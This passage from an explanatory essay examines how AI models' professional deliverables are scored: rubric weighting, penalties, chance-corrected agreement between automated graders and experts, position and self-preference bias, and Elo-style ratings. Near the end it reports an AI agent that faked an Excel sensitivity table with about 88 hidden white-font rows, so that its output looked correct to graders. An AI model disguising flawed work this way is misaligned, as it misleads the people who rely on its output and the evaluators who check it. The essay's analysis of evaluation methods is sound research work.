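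They also based the criteria for their main comparison only on the occupation's general standards. If the criteria come from one particular human report, that report will meet them, and a victory for the human is "close to tautological". The human deliverables averaged 73.7 points out of 100 and those of the three AI agents averaged between 69.6 and 70.3, but there were only 20 tasks and the margins of error overlapped.

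### Rubrics written by models

A model can write a rubric from a request in seconds. *RubricBench* tests whether experts are still needed to write them, using general requests to chatbots, not professional deliverables. *Rubricon* (2026) describes the set as 1,147 examples, each with a task, two responses and a human verdict on which is better.

*RubricBench* (2026) compares criteria written by models with criteria written by people. The best method recovered only 53.8% of the human criteria, even though it started from general criteria that people had chosen. The paper concludes that the rubric is the main bottleneck in this kind of grading. Wang, Zhou and colleagues report that *RubricBench* found a 27% gap between model-written and expert-written rubrics, but don't explain what the percentage measures.

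A bad rubric can reverse a verdict as well as make it less clear. In one programming example from *RubricBench*, the request can't be fulfilled completely, and the human-written rubric requires the response to say so. It passes a response with working code and an honest account of its limits, and fails one that is falsely presented as complete. The model-written rubric instead checks for things like particular software libraries, and it reverses both results because the honest response isn't "complete".

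For the widower, a model might similarly write a criterion that the memo "gives a deadline for serving notice", which memo B meets. Somebody has to work out the right date before the rubric can include it. *Rubricon* includes a more practical test than counting shared criteria: it scores the same responses with both kinds of rubric and checks whether they end up in the same order. Two rubrics with few criteria in common could still give the same memo the higher score.

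### Adding up the marks

Once a grader has marked every criterion, someone has to turn the marks into a score, and the choice of rule can change which deliverable comes out ahead. Suppose the widower's rubric had only five criteria and one penalty, with weights like PRBench's (all invented here):

| Criterion | Weight | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Concludes that the client can recover the copyrights | +10 | met | met |
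| States that he must serve notice by the end of 2026 | +8 | met | not met |
| Explains why the work-for-hire clause fails | +6 | met | met |
| Gives its answer in the first paragraph | +3 | not met | met |
| Has accurate citations | +2 | not met | met |
| Advises him that he can serve notice as late as 2028 | −8 | doesn't apply | applies |

APEX uses the simplest rule, which is to score work by the share of criteria it meets. If we ignore the penalty, memo A meets three of five criteria, or 60%, and memo B meets four, or 80%. Memo B scores higher because tidy citations count as much as the deadline.

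PRBench's rule takes account of the weights:

score = (weights of all criteria met + penalties that apply) / (sum of the positive weights)

The positive weights add up to 29. Memo A earns 10 + 8 + 6 = 24 points and scores 24/29, or 0.83. Memo B earns 10 + 6 + 3 + 2 = 21 points, which would score 0.72, but the penalty reduces its total to 13 and its score to 0.45. The weights put memo A ahead, and the penalty makes the gap much wider.

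Whether memo B should lose 16 points over one date is debatable. Under the rule against overlap, the author should arguably keep only the criterion or the penalty. But with both, a memo loses more points for a wrong deadline than for a missing one. The wrong deadline is more dangerous, since a client who sees no deadline may at least ask about it.

Weights help only if they differ enough. ProfBench's weights run from 1 for "additional" criteria to 4 for "critical" ones, and a critical criterion counts only twice as much as a "minor" one. If the first two criteria in the table were critical, the third "major" and the last two minor, the weights would be 4, 4, 3, 2 and 2, and the memos would tie at 11 out of 15. ProfBench rates 73% of its criteria as major or critical, so its weighted score can't differ much from a simple count.

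### Scores below zero

With penalties, a score can be negative. A memo that met none of the five criteria and gave the wrong deadline would score −8/29, or −0.28. Akyürek and colleagues average a model's scores over all questions, then raise the average to zero if it is negative. If a model wrote memo A for the widower and this memo for another client, and both were graded with the same rubric, its average would be 0.28. Raising each negative score to zero before averaging would give 0.41 instead. Their rule therefore lets a harmful response cancel some of the credit from a good one, which seems right for legal advice.

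The wording of a penalty also affects the score. If the author reworded the last criterion to award eight points for *not* advising notice as late as 2028, there would be 37 points to earn, and memo A would score 0.86 and memo B 0.57. A blank page would score 0.22 because it doesn't give that advice.

Akyürek and colleagues correct for this with a second score, which measures how far a response is from the worst possible result. This score is 0.86 and 0.57 whichever way the author words the criterion. They use it to compare models on one kind of criterion at a time, such as risk disclosure, where a question may have only penalties. The headline scores still follow the first rule.

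The table compares the rules of the four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Criteria a task | Positive weights | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX, extended edition | 15 on average | all equal | none |
| PRBench | 10 to 30 | 1 to 10 | −1 to −10 |
| ProfBench | 15 to 59 | 1 to 4 | none |
| FinProBench | 38 to 49 | 1, 2, 3 or 5 | for catastrophic failures |

In late 2025, GPT-5 scored 67.0% on APEX and 65.9% on ProfBench, whereas no model scored above 51% in either field of PRBench. The benchmarks differ in their questions as well as their scoring rules, so it's impossible to tell how much of the gap is due to PRBench's penalties. Scores from different editions of APEX aren't comparable either, because Bencheck and colleagues average eight attempts at each task, while the first edition took the median of three.

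### All or nothing

If a deliverable has to meet every criterion, memos A and B both fail. This rule makes some sense, because a memo that scores 83% is no use to a client if it gets the deadline wrong. But memo A gets the deadline right and fails because of its citations and because it gives its answer late.

The all-criteria pass rate also depends heavily on the length of the rubric. If a model met each criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass 66% of tasks with four criteria, 21% of tasks with 15 and only 5% of tasks with 29. Real marks aren't independent, because a model that understands a task tends to meet many criteria at once, so actual rates would probably fall more slowly, though adding a criterion can never raise them.

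In June 2026, the leading model on AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. On APEX-Agents 1.1, a benchmark related to APEX for models that use tools to work on their own, a model must also meet every criterion to pass a task, but each task has only about four. A model that passes 3% of tasks with long rubrics could therefore be doing better work than one that passes a much higher share of tasks with short rubrics.

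The human deliverables in FinProBench, which professionals had produced for real use, lost about a quarter of the available points under its general criteria. Most of them would presumably fail an all-criteria test too, so a model's pass rate of 3% doesn't mean that people would do better. To measure how far a model is from professional standards, a researcher would have to grade human deliverables with the same rubric.

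As a compromise, a grader could use PRBench's levels to set a pass rule. Akyürek and colleagues define critically important criteria as those without which a response fails, so the grader could require all of these, allow no critical penalties and use the other criteria only for ranking. Memo A would then pass and memo B would fail, as most lawyers would presumably want. PRBench doesn't use such a rule. With this rule, rubric writers would also need to choose levels more carefully, because the difference between +7 and +8 would decide whether missing a point fails the response.

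### What ends up outside the list

A rubric's score reflects only the qualities and faults that its author thought to list. This is why Mazeika and colleagues didn't use rubrics in the Remote Labor Index.

Rubrics are especially likely to leave out appearance. Formatting was the main reason GPT-5 lost comparisons in GDPval, but only 3.0% of ProfBench's criteria concern style. Wang, Jung and colleagues classify the rest as reasoning (62.9%) or finding the right information (34.1%). A model could therefore produce an ugly, confusing report and lose very few points. Part of the difference comes from the tasks, since ProfBench asks for written reports and GDPval also asks for slides and spreadsheets.

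The demand for objective criteria makes this worse. One ProfBench criterion requires the response to "Present findings clearly to allow for effective use", which is sensible but leaves the grader to decide what "clearly" means. Another requires percentages to have one decimal place, which is easy to check but matters little to most clients. A rubric writer who follows PRBench's rules strictly will write criteria like the second. FinProBench's rules exclude descriptions such as "the analysis is deep and thorough" because they give a grader nothing to verify.

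Professional judgement is hard to capture in a rubric for the same reason. In a ProfBench finance task, an investment bank is considering a new unit for innovative finance in health, social and environmental projects. It wants a memo on an organization that raises money for vaccines on the capital markets, and asks whether other causes could copy the model. One criterion requires the memo to state that vaccines are among the most successful and cost-effective health investments in the world. The memo's advice could be good or bad whether or not it includes that statement. A criterion can check that the memo makes a recommendation, but whether the recommendation is sensible depends on the argument supporting it.

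Authors can avoid the difficulty by writing requests that don't require judgement. TPG's request specifies how to divide the profits, what "total equity value created" means and how to round the answers. Without these instructions, competent bankers could reach different figures, some of which the rubric would count as wrong. Wang, Jung and colleagues say that their detailed requests reduce the risk of penalizing a response that takes another approach. But such requests test whether a model can follow a method, when choosing the method may be the harder part of the job. Brand and Burnham's complaint that GDPval's requests are too tidy could therefore apply even more strongly to rubric benchmarks.

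### Longer answers

A longer memo is more likely to include items on the rubric. Unless the rubric has a penalty or a word limit, the extra text doesn't lower the score, even though the client has to read it.

Wang, Jung and colleagues tested this by changing GPT-5's verbosity, a setting that makes its answers longer or shorter:

| GPT-5's verbosity | Average length in characters | Overall score | Finance | Consulting |
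|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 3,732 | 62.2% | 60.7% | 78.7% |
| Medium | 5,388 | 65.2% | 63.8% | 78.0% |
| High | 7,133 | 66.3% | 65.6% | 78.7% |

They call the effect minimal because each step is about as small as the normal variation between runs. But the score rises by 4.1 points from the shortest answers to the longest, slightly more than the 3.8-point gap between GPT-5 on its medium setting and OpenAI's older o3 model. A developer could gain that much by making the model write longer answers, without making it better at finance.

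The effect differs between fields. In finance the score rises with each step, but in consulting the shortest and longest answers score the same. Word limits may partly explain this. One published consulting task allows 100 words for two of its three parts and 160 for the other, and has criteria that enforce the limits.

However, writing more doesn't make up for missing knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, averaged more than 24,000 characters with its reasoning mode off but scored only 46.6%. On PRBench, Akyürek and colleagues similarly found that three models wrote nearly twice as much as the best ones without scoring higher. Extra length helps when a model can produce the required content but would otherwise leave some of it out.

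A word limit is the easiest remedy, and the widower's rubric has one in criterion 2. But its 22 criteria have equal weight, so a 3,000-word memo would lose less than 5% of its score for breaking the limit. It would have a higher score overall if the extra 1,500 words met two more criteria.

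## How closely automated comparisons match expert verdicts

Without a rubric, an automated grader's verdicts depend heavily on its own knowledge and taste. GDPval is one of the few benchmarks where those verdicts can be checked, because experts judged the same deliverables.

### OpenAI's automated grader

Patwardhan and colleagues trained an experimental grader, based on GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, for the 220 public GDPval tasks. The grader opens the files in an isolated computing environment with software for documents, spreadsheets, images and sound, then picks the model's deliverable or the human's, or declares a tie.

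The sandbox has no internet connection, so the grader can't judge tasks that involve, for example, finding and downloading music. The sandbox runs only Python, which rules out three software development tasks, and the grader handles sounds other than speech poorly. Patwardhan and colleagues mark 12 of the 220 tasks as ungradable because of limitations like these.

Some human deliverables use fonts that the grader's sandbox lacks, so the grader sees a different layout from the one the professional saw. OpenAI's models did the tasks with the same software packages as the grader, so their files probably have this problem less often. A professional could therefore lose a close comparison because of a missing font.

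To check the grader, Patwardhan and colleagues compared its scores with the experts', where 1 is a win for the model, 0.5 a tie and 0 a loss. With H for the expert's score and A for the automated grader's, the formula is:

agreement = average of 1 − |H − A|

The grader's agreement with experts averaged 65.7% over three runs, compared with 70.8% agreement between experts by the same measure. The grader's average excludes the 12 ungradable tasks and any comparison in which the grader hit a system error.

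Patwardhan and colleagues describe the grader as only five points short of the experts, but they still recommend human experts and don't consider the grader a full substitute.

### What chance alone would produce

Five points is a bigger difference than it sounds on a scale from 0 to 100, because no plausible grader scores anywhere near 0. Suppose graders prefer the model's deliverable 40% of the time, call a tie 10% of the time and prefer the human's 50% of the time. Two graders who gave verdicts at random in these proportions would contradict each other in 2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 40% of comparisons. In another 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%, one would call a tie and the other would pick a winner, which counts as half an agreement. Their agreement would be 1 − 0.40 − 0.09 = 0.51.

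The same correction as in Cohen's kappa then gives:

- automated grader and expert: (0.657 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.30
- two experts: (0.708 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.40

The automated grader achieves 93% of the experts' raw agreement rate, but only about three quarters of their agreement beyond chance. The experts' own agreement beyond chance is also modest, at 0.40.

The assumed shares may make the grader's corrected agreement look too high, because the models in the first round included GPT-4o, which won only 12.5% of its comparisons. If experts preferred the model's work in 25% of comparisons across all the models and the human's in 65%, chance agreement would be 0.585. Agreement corrected for chance would then be 0.17 for the grader and 0.30 for the experts.

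Even a program that always answered "human better" without opening a file would agree with experts 55% of the time under the first set of shares. Its agreement would be much higher against a weak model such as GPT-4o, reaching 85% if GPT-4o tied 5% of its comparisons (another assumption) as well as winning 12.5%.

Patwardhan and colleagues found that agreement, both among experts and between experts and the automated grader, was highest for the weakest models. They attribute this to weak models' work being easier to distinguish from a human's and less likely to win. When the human's work wins most comparisons, agreement would rise even if graders were no better at telling good work from bad. Anyone validating an automated grader should therefore test it on strong models, where the verdicts are less one-sided.

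A machine could agree with an expert more often than the 70.8% of the time that experts agree with each other, because individual experts make mistakes. Suppose there are no ties, all comparisons are equally difficult, and 82% of the time each expert picks the deliverable that most experts would prefer. Two experts would then agree about 71% of the time, but a machine that always picked the experts' favourite would agree with a single expert 82% of the time. A machine that agreed with experts only 65.7% of the time would be picking the favourite about 74% of the time, compared with 82% for an expert.

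### Many verdicts together

Developers mostly want to know how good a model is overall, and a grader's random mistakes matter less for that than for judging a single memo. Suppose one model does better work than another on 60% of tasks, and a grader picks the better work 74% of the time. The better model would win about 55% of comparisons (0.6 × 0.74 + 0.4 × 0.26), but one comparison on each of 220 tasks couldn't reliably distinguish 55% from 50%. Random mistakes make models look more alike than they are, so researchers need more comparisons to detect the difference.

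Some evidence suggests that rankings can be accurate despite such noise. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) ranked models on tasks with known correct answers, both by accuracy and by pairwise comparison. The two rankings agreed strongly, despite widespread worries that pairwise comparisons reward style. But a ranking can be right even if many individual verdicts are wrong. Legal memos also differ from tasks with known answers, because a memo can be right about almost everything and still give the widower a ruinously wrong deadline.

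Averaging also doesn't help if the mistakes mostly favour one side. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, offers a version of the benchmark by Patwardhan and colleagues in Inspect, its free evaluation software. The software runs a model on the 220 tasks and saves the files the model produces, which the user can submit to OpenAI for grading. OpenAI grades each submission three times because the grader's verdicts can vary.

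In an October 2025 run described in the institute's documentation, the automated grader gave GPT-5, on its low reasoning setting, a score of 47.3%, with a margin of error of 6.2 points. OpenAI's official leaderboard listed 34.6%, even with ties counted in full.

The institute used different tools and a different sandbox from OpenAI's, so GPT-5 may have produced better files, or the grader, itself a version of GPT-5, may have been more generous than human experts. One run can't separate these explanations. The 12 ungradable tasks can't account for the gap. At least 11 of them must have counted, because OpenAI graded 219 of the 220 tasks, but they make up only 5% of the total. To settle the question, experts would have to judge the same files as the automated grader.

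### A cheaper judge

A small model can also serve as the grader. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) studies how much economic value models produce for the energy they use. It used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, to judge several models' work on all 220 tasks.

This judge compares each AI deliverable with a human expert's, but it also sees a rubric, so its verdicts don't test automated comparison alone. Zeinali and colleagues say that every public GDPval task includes a rubric, which makes it more plausible that the human graders had rubrics too, as Axios reported.

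Zeinali and colleagues compared 32 of the automated judge's verdicts on GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with those of human experts. They counted two verdicts as matching if both rated the AI's work at least as good as the human's, or both rated it worse. The judge's verdicts matched the experts' in 23 of the 32 cases, or 71.9%.

That is higher than the 65.7% for OpenAI's grader, but the two measures differ. When one verdict is a tie and the other is a win, this measure counts full agreement, while GDPval's formula counts half. With only 32 comparisons, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 84%. If experts had accepted 70% of GLM 5.2's work, a program that always answered "at least as good" would have matched them on about 22 of the 32.

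The direction of the nine disagreements matters more than their number. GLM 5.2's success rate would be about right if the judge was too generous as often as it was too harsh, but 28 points too high if it was too generous every time. Zeinali and colleagues value each win or tie at the expert's hours times the occupation's median wage, and each loss at zero, so a lenient judge would also inflate their dollar figures.

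They tried two other inexpensive judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini. Any two of the three gave exactly the same verdict in 72.3% to 77.2% of comparisons, so the results don't depend entirely on the choice of judge. But models could agree because they share a weakness, such as favoring tidy formatting, so their agreement can't replace checking their verdicts against people's.

### Which deliverable comes first

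An automated grader has to read one deliverable before the other. *Position bias* is a tendency to favour the first or the second regardless of quality. If the model's work always came first, a grader biased towards the first deliverable would raise every model's score.

Zeinali and colleagues balance the positions so that neither side gets the favored one more often. This keeps the bias from systematically helping the AI or the human, but it doesn't correct the individual verdicts. Suppose a judge picks whichever deliverable comes first in one comparison out of five, regardless of quality, and a model deserves to win 80% of its comparisons. With balanced positions, it would win 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50%, or 74%. Position bias therefore moves the win rates of both good and bad models towards 50%.

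A more thorough remedy is to show the judge each pair in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie. This doubles the number of gradings but also measures position bias, since a judge without it would rarely change its verdict. There seems to be little recent evidence of how large this bias is for long professional deliverables, where a judge may have to go through dozens of files before reaching the second candidate.

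### From verdicts to ratings

Artificial Analysis uses automated judges to compare models in GDPval-AA, its version of the benchmark. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the procedure for version 2.1. Models can run code and search the web, and they get up to 250 turns for each of the 220 tasks. A judge then receives the request, the reference files and the work of two models, labelled A and B at random. It receives documents as both text and images, so it can detect broken layouts as well as wrong numbers.

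One of three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5, judges each comparison, but Gemini judges all tasks with audio or video. At first, each model being rated meets a wide range of opponents. Later, the system mostly pairs models with similar ratings, because a match between a very good model and a very bad one provides little information.

To turn the verdicts into ratings, Artificial Analysis uses the *Bradley-Terry model*. Each AI model has a single strength, and the difference between two strengths determines how often one should beat the other. On the Elo scale, the formula is:

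expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

Here the gap is the model's rating minus its opponent's, and a tie counts as half a win.

In an invented example, model A wins 55 of 100 comparisons with model B, ties 20 and loses 25. Counting each tie as half a win, A's share is (55 + 10)/100, or 65%. If these were the only two models and B's rating were fixed at 1600, A's would be 1708, because odds of 65 to 35 correspond to a gap of 108 points.

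Now add a model C, which also has 100 comparisons with each of the others. B takes 60% against C, which puts C 70 points below B. A should then be 178 points above C and take 74% against it, but suppose it actually takes only 65%. No set of ratings can reproduce all three results. The usual solution, called maximum likelihood, is to choose the ratings that would make the observed verdicts most probable. They are 1684 for A, 1600 for B and 1552 for C:

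| Pair | Observed share | Share implied by the ratings |
|---|---:|---:|
| A against B | 65% | 62% |
| B against C | 60% | 57% |
| A against C | 65% | 68% |

The ratings match each model's total wins. A's implied shares, for example, add up to the 130 wins observed in 200 comparisons. But the implied share for each pairing is off by about three points. A's rating also fell from 1708 to 1684 although its results against B didn't change, because a model's rating depends on which other models are in the test.

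Mismatches like this can occur when models have different strengths. If C makes excellent slides and A makes poor ones, C may do better against A than you would expect from its overall record. A single rating can't reflect that, and a client who needs slides would be better off with the results for slides alone.

Version 2.1 also allows for imperfect judges with a variant of the method called Crowd-BT, which uses an estimate of the judges' quality based on their past verdicts. If judges picked the wrong deliverable one time in ten, for example, the correction would raise the better model's share from the observed 65% to about 69%, and its lead from 108 points to 137. The correction undoes some of the shrinkage that noisy grading causes, but it can't detect a bias that all the judges share.

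In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* with a rating of 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. A ten-point lead means an expected share of just over 51% of wins in head-to-head comparisons. Each rating has a margin of error of at least 25 points, so the ratings don't show which of the three is best.

### Ratings without a human

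The formula uses only differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every model's rating would change nothing. Someone therefore has to fix the scale by giving one model a set rating. Artificial Analysis now sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600.

In the first version of GDPval-AA, Gemini 3 Pro was the only judge. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.2 initially led with a score of 1428. According to *GDPval-AA v2*, a wiki article on systems-analysis.ru, Artificial Analysis introduced a second version on 15 June 2026 with a new scale that put the human experts' deliverables at about 1,000. Version 2.1 then replaced that reference point with DeepSeek's model.

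Claude Opus 5.5's published score of 1866 can't be meaningfully compared with the 1890 that the older Opus 4.8 had in early June 2026, because the judges and the scale have both changed since then.

More seriously, the ratings no longer measure how the models compare with human professionals. Under the formula, Claude Opus 5.5 would beat the human deliverables about 89% of the time if they belonged at 1500 on the current scale, but only about 32% of the time if they belonged at 2000. The models' ratings could be exactly the same in both cases.

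Researchers already use the scale to report progress. In *WorkFactory*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models on more than 100,000 artificial office tasks, and one model's rating rose from 879 to 1565. By the formula, the trained model should beat the original about 98% of the time. If the judges are sound, this is strong evidence of improvement, but it doesn't show whether either model's work is good enough for an employer to use. Zeng and colleagues call their best model's rating of 1612 "locally estimated", so it comes from their own grading and may differ from the rating Artificial Analysis would have given.

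A human reference point is more informative, but the result depends on which human is chosen. Zeinali and colleagues had deliverables from experts working alone and from experts using AI. GLM 5.2 matched or beat the AI-assisted work about half as often as the unassisted work. Since many professionals now use AI, a model that beats an unaided expert may not beat the person a client would hire.

A human reference point also works badly when the models are much better or much worse than the human. In the Remote Labor Index, for example, the best agent's rating overstated how often it beat freelancers. Regularly comparing people with a few models, from weak to strong, would link ratings to human performance more reliably than one fixed number.

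### Judges from the same family

Self-preference is harder to remove than position bias because a model may favour its own style of writing even when names are hidden. A judge may also pick its own family's work often because that work is better, so the test for self-preference is whether the judge picks that work more often than human experts do.

Patwardhan and colleagues have the data for such a test. They found that their grader agreed less with experts on OpenAI's strong models, and linked this to earlier research on self-preference. Experts also agree less with each other about strong models, which accounts for part of the drop. However, the grader's agreement with experts came closest to the experts' agreement with each other on models from other companies, so the grader seems to have an additional problem with OpenAI's. Readers would need the grader's win rate for each model alongside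 the experts' to tell which way it errs, because low agreement alone doesn't show this.

Self-preference does little harm when all the candidates come from the same model. In one experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues had GPT-5 attempt a task four times and then act as the judge to choose among the attempts. Any preference GPT-5 had for its own style would have applied to all four.

For comparisons between companies, Artificial Analysis uses its panel of three judges, which reduces self-preference but doesn't remove it. Suppose each judge gives its own family six extra wins in every 100 comparisons (an invented figure). Claude Opus 5.5 would have a Claude judge in about a third of its matches with Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it would gain two wins in 100. Between closely matched models, that would add about 14 rating points, more than its ten-point lead. Kimi K3.1 Pro has no judge from its own family,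 and neither do the models from Meta and DeepSeek. A panel with no judges from the competitors' families would be fairer, but the companies that make the best competing models also tend to make the best judges.

Artificial Analysis checked the judges of its legal benchmark for self-preference and found minimal bias. That finding may not apply to the GDPval-AA panel, because the legal judges mark criteria, which leaves less room for taste than choosing between two memos. Two of the three legal judges are also different models from those on the GDPval-AA panel, and the third is a newer version of Claude.

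Taste also affects how much weight a judge gives to appearance. Artificial Analysis removed GDPval-AA from its overall index in version 5.0, and the index now relies more on AA-Briefcase. AA-Briefcase has judges compare two deliverables separately on the quality of the analysis and on presentation, and uses a rubric to check the facts and conclusions. It converts the rubric results into artificial matches so that all three assessments count toward one rating. In the widower's case, memo B could win on presentation without its clean citations helping it on the law. But the judge of the analysis would still have to notice the wrong deadline, unless the rubric already listed the right one.

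## How closely automated rubric grading matches expert marks

If a rubric states the correct deadline, for example, an automated grader only has to find the date in a memo and check that it matches. Several research groups have measured how reliably automated graders make such checks by having experts mark the same criteria.

### A panel of three graders

For the first edition of APEX, Vidgen, Fennelly and colleagues used a panel of three graders: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Sonnet 4. Each marked every criterion, and the majority decided. To test the panel, the researchers had experts mark one model's responses on all 5,818 criteria in the benchmark. The panel agreed with the experts on 89% of the criteria. Agreement ranged from 84.3% in law to 94.5% in consulting.

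Voting helped very little. Each of the three graders alone agreed with the experts on 87.7% to 88.4% of the criteria, and the majority vote agreed on 89%. If each grader had made mistakes on 12% of the criteria, independently of the others, the majority would have been wrong on only about 4%, rather than 11%. The three graders must therefore usually have disagreed with the experts on the same criteria.

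The models may share weaknesses, some criteria may be ambiguous, or the experts may have made mistakes. Nobody reviewed the experts' marks, so when an expert marked a criterion wrongly, a correct mark from the panel counted as an error. A second expert's marks on a few hundred of the disputed criteria would have shown how often this happened.

For the extended edition, Bencheck and colleagues replaced the panel with Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. They say this is faster and more transparent and keeps the quality high, which seems fair given how little the vote had added. But the panel also limited self-preference, because Google's model had only one of the three votes. Now its mark is final, and three of the ten models on the leaderboard are Google's, including Gemini 2.5 Pro itself.

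### Experts disagree too

An agreement of 89% is hard to interpret without knowing how often two experts would agree. Akyürek and colleagues measured both for PRBench. They had two experts and several candidate graders mark responses by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 tasks:

| | Kappa with experts | Macro F1 with experts |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
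| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

*Macro F1* is the average of the agreement on "met" and the agreement on "not met". For the invented table of 100 memos near the start, these were 96% and 20%, so macro F1 is 0.58. It is a much better guide than the raw agreement of 92%, because a grader can't score well on it by recognizing only the common answer. When two graders mark the same share of criteria as met, kappa is exactly twice macro F1 minus one.

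o4-mini's agreement with an expert is slightly higher than the agreement between the two experts by kappa, and slightly lower by macro F1. These differences are too small to matter, and Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini because it costs less to run. Claude Haiku 4.5 was noticeably worse than the other graders.

Automated grading did even better in finance, where AI models agreed with analysts more often than the analysts agreed with each other. For *FinResearchBench II*, Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) gathered reports from ten AI products on each of 104 questions that people had put to a commercial research service, such as requests to compare two stocks. Three financial analysts, each with about ten years' experience, and three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro) marked a sample of 4,052 items, where an item is one criterion applied to one report. A model and an analyst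 agreed on 84.8% of items on average (kappa 0.694), while two analysts agreed on 81.1% (kappa 0.622).

Careless mistakes by the analysts would lower the analysts' agreement with each other most, so the automated graders aren't necessarily better judges of finance. Language models also wrote all the criteria, and may have written ones that are easy for language models to apply.

For Chinese law, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LexRubric*, report similar agreement from a much smaller grader, Qwen3.6-27B. They had three legal experts mark six models' answers to 50 legal questions, with an average of about 19 criteria per question. The grader agreed with an expert on 79.4% of the criteria, with a kappa of 0.589. (This is the same as the kappa between PRBench's two experts, but that's a coincidence.)

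Part of the disagreement may come from the grader's instructions, which are to fail an answer that is too general or that meets the criterion only after several steps of inference. A human lawyer who understands the answer's intended point might pass it.

The percentages in these last two studies are fairly trustworthy because the marks were split almost evenly between "met" and "not met", as shown by the chance agreement of about 50% implied by the percentages and kappas. A grader that marked every criterion as met would have agreed with the experts only about half the time. The same calculation isn't possible for the 89% on APEX, which has no kappa. That figure would mean a kappa of 0.78 if the marks were evenly divided, but only about 0.39 if 90% of the criteria were met.

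### What a split vote reveals

Luan and colleagues also found that a panel of machine graders is more useful for identifying items that need an expert than for majority voting. Their three machines were unanimous on 3,436 of the 4,052 items. The analysts were also unanimous on 83% of those, and in these cases the two groups gave the same mark 98.7% of the time. When the machines split, the analysts also split in 60% of cases. A benchmark maker could therefore let machines mark the items they agree on and send the other 15% to an expert.

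Luan and colleagues instead used split votes to throw out criteria. They started with 14,450 and kept only the 3,687 on which all three machines agreed for all ten reports. Then they dropped the criteria that gave every report the same mark, which left 2,600. Nearly all the criteria dropped at this stage were met by every report. Removing them didn't change the ranking of the ten products, but it widened the gap between the best and the worst from 26 points to 36.

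The strict rule, which requires unanimity, makes the marks more reproducible. But when a model repeated its marking three times, its marks changed most often on criteria about insight and least often on those about following instructions. The rule will therefore tend to remove the criteria that require judgement, which a client might care about most.

### Spreadsheets with hidden rows

Most of these studies used written answers, where a grader can find everything it needs in the text. *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder case, with 25 tasks in which an AI model must build a complete financial model in Excel, for example to decide whether a private equity firm should buy the games company Electronic Arts. The ten tasks that professionals completed took them 18 hours on average.

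The rubrics are also more elaborate than checklists. A spreadsheet that uses the wrong company filing or financial year automatically gets zero. Otherwise, the grader picks a level in each category. For example, a spreadsheet gets 50 points in the sources category if every reference is permitted and clearly labelled, but only 20 if one label is imprecise.

Krumdick and colleagues compared human scores on the ten tasks with those of an automated grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could read Excel files and look up company filings. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.204 without a rubric and 0.627 with the rubric, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring the correlations shows that the grader's scores accounted for 4% of the variation in human scores without the rubric and 39% with it.

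Some of that improvement may not come from the rubric itself. For the test without a rubric, someone with no financial expertise wrote a short prompt asking for a score from 0 to 100. One page of instructions from a banker might have worked better. The study shows that an expert's detailed rubric works better than a layperson's brief guidance, but not how much of the detail is necessary.

Even with the rubric, the automated grader scored the AI models too high. Human graders gave GPT-5.4 an average of 70.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 61.8% on the ten tasks. The automated grader gave them 87.5% and 83.0% on all 25 tasks. The other 15 tasks may have been easier, but Krumdick and colleagues also found that the automated grader scored too high when they compared the two kinds of grade directly. A high correlation can't rule this out, because adding 20 points to every automated score wouldn't change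 the correlation.

Human graders gave the professionals' own spreadsheets an average of 77.2%, six points more than they gave GPT-5.4's. The automated grader gave GPT-5.4 87.5%, so comparing that score with the professionals' 77.2% would wrongly suggest that GPT-5.4 had done better.

Some of the faults were also hard to find. Excel has a built-in feature that shows how a result changes with two assumptions, but one AI agent imitated it with about 88 hidden rows in a white font. The visible numbers could look fine, so a grader had to inspect the workings to find the problem. A criterion such as "includes a sensitivity table" doesn't require that inspection.

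### Agreement compared with the experts' own

A comparison of four of the studies suggests that the graders differed less than the experts did. For ProfBench, I have no direct kappa between grader and expert, so the table uses a value converted from the final grader's macro F1.

| Benchmark | Measure | Grader and experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| PRBench | kappa | 0.60 | 0.59 |
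| FinResearchBench II | kappa | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| ProfBench | kappa | about 0.57 | 0.91 |
| FrontierFinance | correlation | 0.63 | 0.97 to 0.99 |

The automated graders' agreement with experts always lies between about 0.57 and 0.69, although a correlation isn't strictly comparable with a kappa. Agreement between experts ranges from 0.59 to nearly 1, so whether a grader "matches experts" depends largely on how well the experts agree with each other. The grader's kappa is about the same on PRBench and ProfBench, but it matches the agreement between experts on PRBench and falls far short of it on ProfBench.

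It isn't clear why ProfBench's experts agreed so well. Reviewers had sent many of the criteria back for improvement before Wang, Jung and colleagues had two more experts re-mark 1,127 response-criterion pairs. Clearer criteria would help experts agree, but they should have helped the automated graders too. In FrontierFinance, a finance analyst supervised the graders and checked their scorecards, which may have brought their scores closer together.

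### Favouring one company's work

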